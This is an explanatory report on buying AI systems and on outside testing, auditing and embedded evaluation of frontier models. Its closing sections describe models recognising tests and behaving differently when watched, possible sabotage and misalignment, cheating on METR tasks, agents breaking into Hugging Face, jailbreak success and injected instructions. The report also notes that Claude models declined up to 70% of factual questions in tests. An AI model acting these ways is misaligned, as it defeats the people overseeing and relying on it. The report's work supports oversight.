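OMB recognises part of this problem. Agencies must ask about the model even when it is built into other software. They may also ask a vendor to disclose its changes to the model, such as its own prompts, filters and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), but OMB doesn't require them to ask, even though almost every product built on someone else's model will have some of these changes. OMB also warns that an agency buying through a reseller may get only the information the developer is willing to share.

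The vendor may depend on the developer just as much. According to Legal 500, a contractor under GSA's clause can be responsible for meeting the requirements even if it doesn't control the model, and may need the model's provider to tell it about changes and security incidents. The EU's standard form won't provide this information, because it has no field for safety test results. The hospital should therefore ask what the developer must tell the vendor under their contract.

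Under the Australian standard, an agency that fine-tunes a model it bought takes over the vendor's responsibility for applying the standard. If the hospital trained the assistant further on its own letters, neither the developer nor the vendor would have tested the resulting model.

### When the model changes after the purchase

Six months later, the vendor might replace Sonnet 5.5 with the cheaper Haiku 5.5. The assistant would have the same name and look the same to staff, but it would have Haiku's known weaknesses in conversations about self-harm. The hospital's acceptance test results would no longer apply to the product it was using.

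The contract is the best place to deal with this. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*, which Australian agencies can adapt, is stricter about planned changes than GSA's clause:

| | GSA clause | Australian template |
|---|---|---|
| Planned change | 30 days' notice of a material change, such as replacing the model | 90 days' notice, including for retraining and tuning |
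| Worse performance | Contractor must report a material decline within seven days | Buyer can demand a plan to fix it, due within five days |
| Testing | Government may run its own automated assessments | Changes must go through the original acceptance tests |
| Last resort | Suspend use at any time | End the contract or reduce its scope if the vendor doesn't fix the problem |

The Australian terms would suit the hospital better because they would let it test Haiku 5.5 on the same 400 messages before any patient was affected. They would also delay updates. If the vendor had announced a move to Claude Opus 5 on the day of that model's release, July 24, 2026, the change could not have taken effect until October 22, by which time Anthropic had already released Opus 5.5. The 90-day wait also applies to error corrections, although another clause requires the vendor to repair faults quickly. A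 hospital could reasonably ask for 90 days before a change of model and allow urgent security fixes immediately.

The European Commission's (2023) model clauses for buying high-risk AI instead define a "substantial modification" as a change after delivery that affects whether the system complies with the clauses or that alters its intended purpose. Somebody therefore has to judge the effect of a change before knowing whether it counts, and the vendor might conclude in good faith that replacing Sonnet with Haiku was too minor to count. The clauses are voluntary, as the Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map: EU Model Clauses for AI Procurement* points out, so the hospital could write in a stricter definition.

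Sometimes the developer forces the change by retiring a model. GSA's contractors must then tell the agency within five business days of hearing from the developer, and use their best efforts to provide the successor. This keeps the service running, but possibly on a model the agency hasn't tested.

Repeating the test will catch large changes more reliably than small ones. If serious errors rose from eight in 400 messages to 16 in a fresh set of 400, a gap that wide would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the assistant had not changed. Using the same messages both times makes the comparison more sensitive, because clinicians can look closely at the replies that got better or worse. The hospital should also keep some messages hidden from the vendor, so that the assistant can't be tuned to the test.

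### What buyers' demands cost vendors

Vendors have reasonable objections to some of these demands. PSC (2026), a trade association for US government contractors, asked GSA in August to phase in its clause and reduce the compliance burden. It also said the duties that the draft passed down to developers of open-weight models were "unworkable". Anyone can download such a model and build a product on it, so its developer may not know that a contractor is selling it to the government.

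GSA accepted part of this argument. FedScoop reports that the final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued over the summer that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". The change exempts a developer that never handles the data, but it leaves the agency with less information from the company that knows most about the model.

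GSA conceded less on vendors' standard terms. The clause still overrides a contractor's commercial agreements, and Mondaq expects industry to keep objecting. A vendor that sells the same service to thousands of customers can't easily follow different rules on data and updates for each one. But a hospital that accepts the standard terms may also be letting the vendor change the model without notice.

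Vendors also spend time answering customers' questionnaires. Suppose a vendor has 500 customers and each sends its own form, which takes 20 hours to complete. The vendor would spend 10,000 hours on them, about a year's work for six people. If the customers agreed on one form and each added a few questions that took two hours to answer, the total would fall to 1,020 hours. Small vendors would benefit most, since they may have no one assigned to fill in forms.

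Transparency pages and system cards already save some of this work, because a vendor can answer common questions with a link. But a link is a poor answer to a specific question, as Anthropic's replies to the G7 questionnaire showed. The hospital could accept links for the usage policy and the model's general test results, and require written answers about its patients' data, the vendor's instructions and changes to the model. Those questions would be few, and the vendor couldn't answer them by copying from a previous customer's form.

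## How independent tests and audits work

The hospital can test the assistant it wants to buy, but its clinicians couldn't judge whether the underlying model would help someone grow a dangerous virus. They also couldn't try the model before its release or find out how closely its developer monitors it. Outside specialists can do some of this work. SecureBio, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do in biology, has tested several models before their release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

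### An outside test, step by step

The developer and the tester first agree on which risks the tester will examine, which version of the model it will get and for how long, who pays, and what the tester may publish. Outsiders rarely see these contracts, so *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which covers twelve evaluation projects, relies on outward signs to judge the testers' access and independence. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, some contracts can stop a testing firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

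The developer then gives the tester access to a checkpoint. SecureBio asks for one as close as possible to the version customers will use, with the same tools, settings and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, which shows what an attacker could get from the model if the safeguards failed.

Testers may have very little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four business days. Under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside tests, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Four days looks especially short for a model that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable the company had ever broadly deployed. Dave Kasten of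 Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

Testers need time for elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do, because a model may manage a dangerous task only occasionally. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of attempts, and a team can make 50 attempts in four days. The chance that all 50 fail is 0.98^50, or 36%. In 20 days the team could make 250 attempts, and the chance of missing the ability would fall to 0.6%. The team could also use the extra days to write better prompts and fix broken tests, which may matter more than the number of attempts.

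Next, the tester scores the answers. SecureBio checks whether a model has already seen the questions. It keeps some test items completely private and regularly compares models' scores on those items with their scores on the rest. If a model got 90 out of 100 shared questions right but only 70 out of 100 private ones of similar difficulty, SecureBio would have good reason to suspect a leak, but a private score of 85 could easily be due to chance.

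SecureBio protects the shared questions as well. It withholds the solutions from developers, forbids them to train on any part of its tests, and reports only overall scores so that a developer can't work out which questions its model failed and train it to pass them. It also adds canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that help people find copies of a test that have leaked online.

The developer sees SecureBio's report before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal, but it can't have a result removed just because it is unflattering. SecureBio also withholds details that could help someone cause harm, and it states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

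Finally, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's when it considers publication appropriate, so that readers can see its findings in context. For example, a buyer would learn about the four days from its Astra disclosure, but not from a score alone.

### How the depth of access changes the result

A test can miss a dangerous ability that the model has, or raise a false alarm about one it lacks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that better access for testers reduces both errors. It divides access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

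With "black-box" access, testers can send the model questions and read its answers, but they can't look inside it. Safeguards can therefore hide what the model can do. If a model could answer 80 of 100 dangerous questions correctly but refused 60 of the 100 at random, it would score only about 32. A developer can fix this particular problem by giving testers a version that doesn't refuse.

"Grey-box" access gives testers a limited view of a model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of choosing the correct next step in a dangerous procedure. Testers who see only its answers would need hundreds of attempts to estimate that figure well, but with access to the probabilities they may be able to read it directly.

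Testers with "white-box" access can examine all the model's internal activity and train the model further. Extra training can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. An attacker who stole the model's weights could do the same, so this is a realistic test if theft is a concern.

False alarms often come from chance or missing information. Suppose a harmless model has a 5% chance of crossing a warning threshold on each of 10 independent tests. It would cross at least one threshold 40% of the time. If the testers reran every test that raised an alarm and counted only repeated alarms, that figure would fall to about 2.5%. But they could then miss a real danger if the model passed the second run by chance. Running each test many times would be better, though it takes more time.

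Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three Access Levels:

| Access Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A model with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A very large jump in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

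They believe these levels match three standards of "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice mentions but doesn't define. In practice, access is often limited and brief. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What AEF-1 requires

Transluce's *Governance* dates the AEF-1 standard to December 4, 2025. Transluce, a non-profit research group, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the other founding members include METR, RAND and SecureBio, and the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

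AEF-1 is voluntary. An evaluator that adopts it fills in a checklist about the conditions of each test, which readers can use to judge the result. SecureBio helped write the standard and describes how it meets each part:

| Subject in AEF-1 | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Asks for versions with and without safeguards, and says in its public report if access was insufficient |
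| Conflicts of interest | Sometimes accepts money to cover the cost of a test, but never on terms that depend on the results; discloses funding and other conflicts |
| Control of the analysis | Chooses its own methods, interprets the evidence and writes its own public reports |
| Reporting | Lists the tests, tools, settings, model versions and dates of access |
| Sensitive information | Withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property, but doesn't let developers hide poor results |

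Evaluators must have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Charnock and colleagues find this phrase too general to show when a test needs grey-box or white-box access. Some flexibility makes sense, since testing whether a model flatters its users requires less access than searching for hidden abilities. But the wording largely leaves evaluators to decide how much access is sufficient, and they may not want to tell a developer that it gave them too little.

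Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes a more serious complaint about conflicts of interest. The checklist's question covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, could truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

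When METR assessed Anthropic before the company's stock market listing, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the conflict itself, and Bak-Coleman links to those disclosures. A less open evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing the talks.

AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Goodfire became an outside assessor at OpenAI in November 2026, and Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it. The example reveals a gap in the rules but no misconduct, since Bak-Coleman doesn't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

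The standard's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably covers discussions about a job and recent employment, but evaluators are more likely to remember a conflict if the checklist includes a question about it. A question about the previous four years would add one line.

Some movement of staff between developers and evaluators is hard to avoid. A commenter on the forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* points out that financial regulators also hire from the industry they oversee, because few other people understand it. Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for people who move in either direction, which would keep experienced people in the field without letting them assess a company they have just left.

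### What an audit can check

An outside test mostly shows how a model behaves, but much of the risk depends on the company's conduct, which an auditor can't assess without records that the public can't see. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or user data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses internally and never sells.

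Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. An auditor could take a random sample of agent sessions and check whether the monitoring software recorded each one, which they couldn't learn by questioning the finished model. If 2% of sessions went unmonitored, a sample of 150 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.98^150).

But the calculation works only if the auditor samples from all the sessions. If the company left some computers off the list, either by mistake or on purpose, the auditor could check thousands of sessions and still miss the problem. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels grade audits partly by how much of this kind of trust they require. The third column below follows from what the auditor sees and has to take on trust at each level:

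| Level | How the auditor works | What the audit can help rule out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines mainly a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company | Faults that show up in that system or in the records the company provides | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company more broadly | Some false claims about the company's wider practices | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
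| AAL-3 | Takes less for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Most honest mistakes and omissions, but not a determined deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can check the evidence even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor | Any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

These grades are separate from Charnock and colleagues' Access Levels. A tester could have white-box access to one model (AL3) and still know nothing about the company's other models or its internal rules, so the tester's work might support no more than AAL-1.

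Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 out of reach for both technical and organisational reasons. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to establish that the company has left nothing out, which might mean accounting for all its computing power and what each part was doing. The company would have to show outsiders its most valuable secrets or prove facts about them without revealing them. Tools for such proofs exist, but Charnock and colleagues say they need to become more efficient on large computations and easier to use. One kind, the secure enclave, still requires everyone involved to be online at the same time.

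Correct audit findings may also become misleading within days or weeks, because companies constantly change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include the assumptions behind it and to expire when one of them no longer holds.

They also propose that governments require audits in public purchasing, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. A single hospital has little influence over Anthropic or OpenAI, but a national health service could make an AAL-1 audit a condition of every bid. A buyer that demanded AAL-3 today would exclude every vendor, and even AAL-1 could exclude small developers if only a few firms can do the audits. The buyer would still need its own acceptance test.

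### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 29, 2026, executives of six leading AI developers signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. Because the pledge allows either an auditor or an evaluator, it could cover both a firm that tests one model for a week and a firm that spends a year examining a company's records.

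In the opinion article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance services, so it would gain from stricter rules about who may provide them. The question is still a good one while the field has no "auditor of auditors".

Earlier that month, Anthropic had announced the field's first "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. They come from the consulting firm Accenture, and its specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that the evaluators will be able to observe training, speak to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models.

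Embedded evaluators can look for problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points to the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It happened long before a final checkpoint existed, so testing the final checkpoint couldn't have caught it. Apollo adds that the danger often depends on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for example whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in the argument.

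Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for the evaluation. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

Three days after the middle of the month, on September 18, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for five conditions, and the Accenture arrangement doesn't clearly meet most of them:

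| Condition in the letter | Anthropic's arrangements |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have editorial control and no other significant business with the developer | Joint business group with Accenture |
| Several organisations with different expertise | Accenture first, then METR in October |
| Openness about methods, findings, access and terms | Reporting terms unsettled when Anthropic named Accenture |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Anthropic pays Accenture directly |
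| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Access similar to an employee's |

The Enron case gives some reason for concern about the first condition. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how the American energy company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees. Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed. Research on financial auditing has found that such incentives push auditors towards conclusions that managers like.

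In Accenture's defence, a very large consulting firm depends less on any one client than a small non-profit does, and a public failure would damage its reputation with its other clients. But Arthur Andersen was also a large firm, and it still failed as Enron's auditor. Anthropic could reduce the concern by publishing the contract, disclosing how much other business the two companies do with each other, and letting Accenture publish its findings without Anthropic's approval.

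Control over publication was still in dispute in October. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as October 5, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. If Anthropic counts Accenture as new, it may be able to block or change the first embedded reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

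Anthropic then gave METR employee-level access as well. METR has no comparable consulting business, but its team is small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argues that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and would leave some risks unreviewed.

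A small team can still do useful work if its task is narrow. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends starting with three areas: how the developer monitors its internal agents, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether the model behaves as the developer intended. It also recommends that the work be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every three months. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to prove or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. Readers could then see which claims the team had checked and which it hadn't reached.

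### Dependence on the developer

Even an evaluator that takes no money needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. METR has disclosed that it has an incentive to stay on good terms with developers because they give it access to unreleased models and let it use products without paying for all the computing power. Without falsifying anything, an evaluator in this position might choose a milder word or leave out a doubtful finding.

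Some groups depend on developers less than others. Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a Redwood representative writes that losing its official relationships with developers would be "by no means an existential threat". Redwood would still lose the access that comes with those relationships, and the public would not learn what Redwood might have found.

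Changing who chooses and pays the evaluators would do more. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund them. Koivula and Tlaie see a precedent in Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. The association became the first TÜV, one of a group of organisations that now certify products from cars to medical devices. If a shared fund paid evaluators, no developer could punish one by ending its contract. The fund wouldn't guarantee evaluators access, so Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. Illinois's compulsory audits, due from 2028, will partly do this.

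### Whether tests predict real behaviour

Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results apply much beyond the settings of the test. The problem grows as testers move from a single model to agents that use tools and work with one another, because each addition creates another way for results to vary. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, called the situation "a mess".

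Models may also detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in tests and act differently after release. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real cases, but detects 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of only 1%. Running more tests of the same kind would make that estimate more precise, but no closer to 5%.

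Apollo proposes giving testers deeper access, including white-box access to a model's internal activity. This might let them detect when the model has recognised a test, or suppress that recognition and see whether its behaviour changes. Evaluators embedded in the company could also study records of the model's behaviour in everyday work, where there were fewer signs of a test.

The tests still have value despite these weaknesses. Mallen himself thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they aren't doing it to pursue a goal beyond that task. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that test results are among the best evidence the industry has about safety. A bad result is usually easier to interpret than a good one, because it shows that the model can do the harmful thing.

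### Security and secrets

Each outsider given deep access to a model adds to the risk of leaks or misuse. Charnock and colleagues give several examples. A tester who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and design. A tester with a version that lacks safeguards could use it for a cyberattack. An evaluator that works for several developers might accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

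Developers can limit these risks with precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of every file a visitor opens, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not take them away. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a paper from a British defence think tank that Google supported, includes a matrix of access and risk and a set of security controls. These measures take staff time. Charnock and colleagues consider this a real burden on developers but think the benefits may outweigh it.

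Some precautions could weaken the evaluation. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion include having a developer's employees watch embedded teams work. An engineer might not tell an evaluator about a safety problem while a colleague is in the room. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for one-on-one conversations with staff.

Evaluators have secrets to protect as well. If a developer could see SecureBio's private questions, it could train a model to answer them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that any arrangement has to protect both sides. This is hard when the model runs on the developer's computers, because the evaluator has to send the questions there.

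### When a good report misleads

Developers see outside assessment as an addition to their own work. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, describes a process in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards. Outsiders can help "where appropriate" by confirming the results, adding an independent method or supplying expertise that the company lacks. This division of labour makes sense for many tests, since the company knows its model best. But it lets the developer decide when an outside assessment is appropriate, and developers with something to hide have the strongest reason to avoid one.

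The Center for Democracy & Technology, which asked NIST for better guidance on whole systems, supports careful outside assessment. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns, however, that a poorly designed assessment system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, yet an employer could still point to a completed audit if a rejected applicant complained.

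The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point about the September promises. When a developer announces that evaluators have employee-level access, buyers learn that the evaluators could find problems, but not whether they looked or what they found. The announcement may still improve the developer's reputation months before anyone publishes a result.

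Evaluators can reduce this risk by stating what they didn't check as clearly as what they did. Buyers have to read those statements too. SecureBio spent four days testing Astra on biology. If a vendor described its Astra-based hospital assistant as "independently tested for safety", the claim would be true, but the test had nothing to do with patients' messages.

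## What outside checks have found

In September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 as "a major step up from Opus 5" and named two outside organisations, METR and Frontier Design, that had tested it before release. METR had studied a much narrower question than whether Anthropic's safety claims were correct, though the hospital's buyer might assume it had checked them.

### Agreement on Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

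METR (2026) examined whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's own research, either through Opus 5.5 or through the models Anthropic used while developing it. METR had API access for 10 business days and gave the model five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5* summarises the results. Opus 5.5 did moderately better than Claude Fable 5.1, with no sudden jump. On long tasks, it showed weaknesses that a human specialist would probably have avoided, and METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic says these findings are consistent with its own assessment, which placed Opus 5.5 below the company's higher threshold for this ability.

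METR called Opus 5.5's gains "moderate", while Anthropic called the model a "major step up". The two assessments are consistent because METR compared Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 and Anthropic compared it with Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 only matches Fable 5.1 on most work.

METR took no payment, which makes its agreement more credible. But Anthropic could edit METR's summary before printing it in the system card, though METR approved the final text. METR says it did not assess the model's alignment, so the hospital can't count METR's test as support for Anthropic's honesty scores.

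Tests by the security firm Irregular fit OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as its most capable broadly deployed model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved more than twice as many challenges on real software and hardware as GPT-5.6 Sol, though it did not solve most of the harder ones. Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

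This result is easier to trust than a finding of no danger would be. But Irregular worked with OpenAI on the tests and thanks the company for its "commitment to testing and security". Irregular doesn't say who paid for the work, although evaluators should disclose this under AEF-1.

An outside test result also depends on the tester's scoring choices. How METR scored cheating mattered even more for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.4. METR estimated that the model could handle tasks of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable, but a vendor could still quote it and truthfully name METR as the source.

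### Two disputed scores from 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI said its o3 model could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI had created with OpenAI's funding. Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

The gap is too wide to be due to chance. Epoch used 290 problems, which gives its score of 10% a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 14%. OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180, which would give its score of 25% an interval of roughly 19% to 32%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different set of problems. OpenAI had said its result came from aggressive computing settings, and it had since tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. Both scores may have been accurate, but customers could only buy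 the model that scored 10%.

Meta had a similar dispute over Llama 4 that month. It advertised a score of 1417 for its Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That put Maverick in second place, but Meta had submitted an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, not the one it released for download. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer.

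*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high.

LMArena tightened its policies after the dispute. Anthropic's recent cards give the configuration that produced each score, and under AEF-1, evaluators should list the versions and settings they tested. These changes make a repeat of either case easier to spot. But Reuel and colleagues found that most published results still lack at least one setting needed to repeat the test, so the hospital should ask whether it can buy the exact version that was scored.

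### Tests by a rival and a government

In another kind of outside check, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so the tests would show how the models themselves behaved.

OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but gave more wrong answers. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help simulated users with harmful requests, and that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models.

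Anthropic's praise for o3 is credible because Anthropic had a commercial reason to find faults. Its criticism of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 needs more caution, since Anthropic designed the tests and knew much more about getting good behaviour from Claude than from OpenAI's models. The factual results don't establish a single best model, because the caution that suits a hospital could make a model useless to a ministry brainstorming slogans.

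Government testing can help when a developer publishes little about risk, which Stanford's index found was true of DeepSeek. In September 2025, the US government's CAISI published test results for three DeepSeek models. It didn't need the company's permission to test them because anyone can download the models' weights.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that attackers had planted in the material the agents read. The second result matters more for a hospital whose assistant reads messages from strangers.

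The American government competes with China over AI, and the US commerce secretary used the results to argue against relying on foreign models. That gives readers a reason to check the findings. Other testers can download the same weights and repeat the tests, which outsiders can't do with an unreleased American model.

### The same conclusion for a different reason

Some outsiders check a developer's argument instead of testing its model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight numbered claims to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Anthropic had previously estimated the risk as "very low", and says it raised the estimate because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

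In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic included in the internal version of the report but withheld from the public one led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

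The reason for a rating matters because models keep improving. If a model is safe only because it can't yet do serious damage, each more capable model needs a new argument that it is safe. Anthropic's hub rates both Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 "low", but a buyer who sees only that word can't tell how long it is likely to remain true.

One part of the report shows why strong conclusions are hard to support. Anthropic claims that severe hidden misalignment across a wide range of situations is "very unlikely", based on four arguments that it says each support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose the odds start even, and each argument is three times as likely to come out favourably if the model is safe as if it is not. Four independent arguments would raise the odds of safety to 81 to 1 (3⁴). If all four could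 fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising tests, the odds might be only 3 to 1. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, so in this case the company allowed serious criticism to be published.

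METR has judged some of Anthropic's other arguments more favourably. In March 2026, it found that Anthropic had "generally clearly represented" the evidence in a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work (METR, 2026). Two months later, it found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, and said it expected the company to revise the public version (METR, 2026). This mixed record makes it less likely that METR automatically approves or criticises whatever Anthropic sends it.

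### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's researchers had much more access in their largest study of Anthropic, but they gave readers much less evidence. Four of them spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the Opus 5.5 system card had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more six weeks earlier. The two figures are compatible because the card gave only a minimum.

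In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. According to the hub, Opus 5.5, a September model, did not cross Anthropic's "higher threshold". The two findings cover different models and may refer to different thresholds, and Anthropic also updated its threshold for automated research in the August report, so a buyer can't tell from the hub whether METR and Anthropic disagree.

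METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up their AI development too, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

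That defence is reasonable, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether another expert would have read it differently. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

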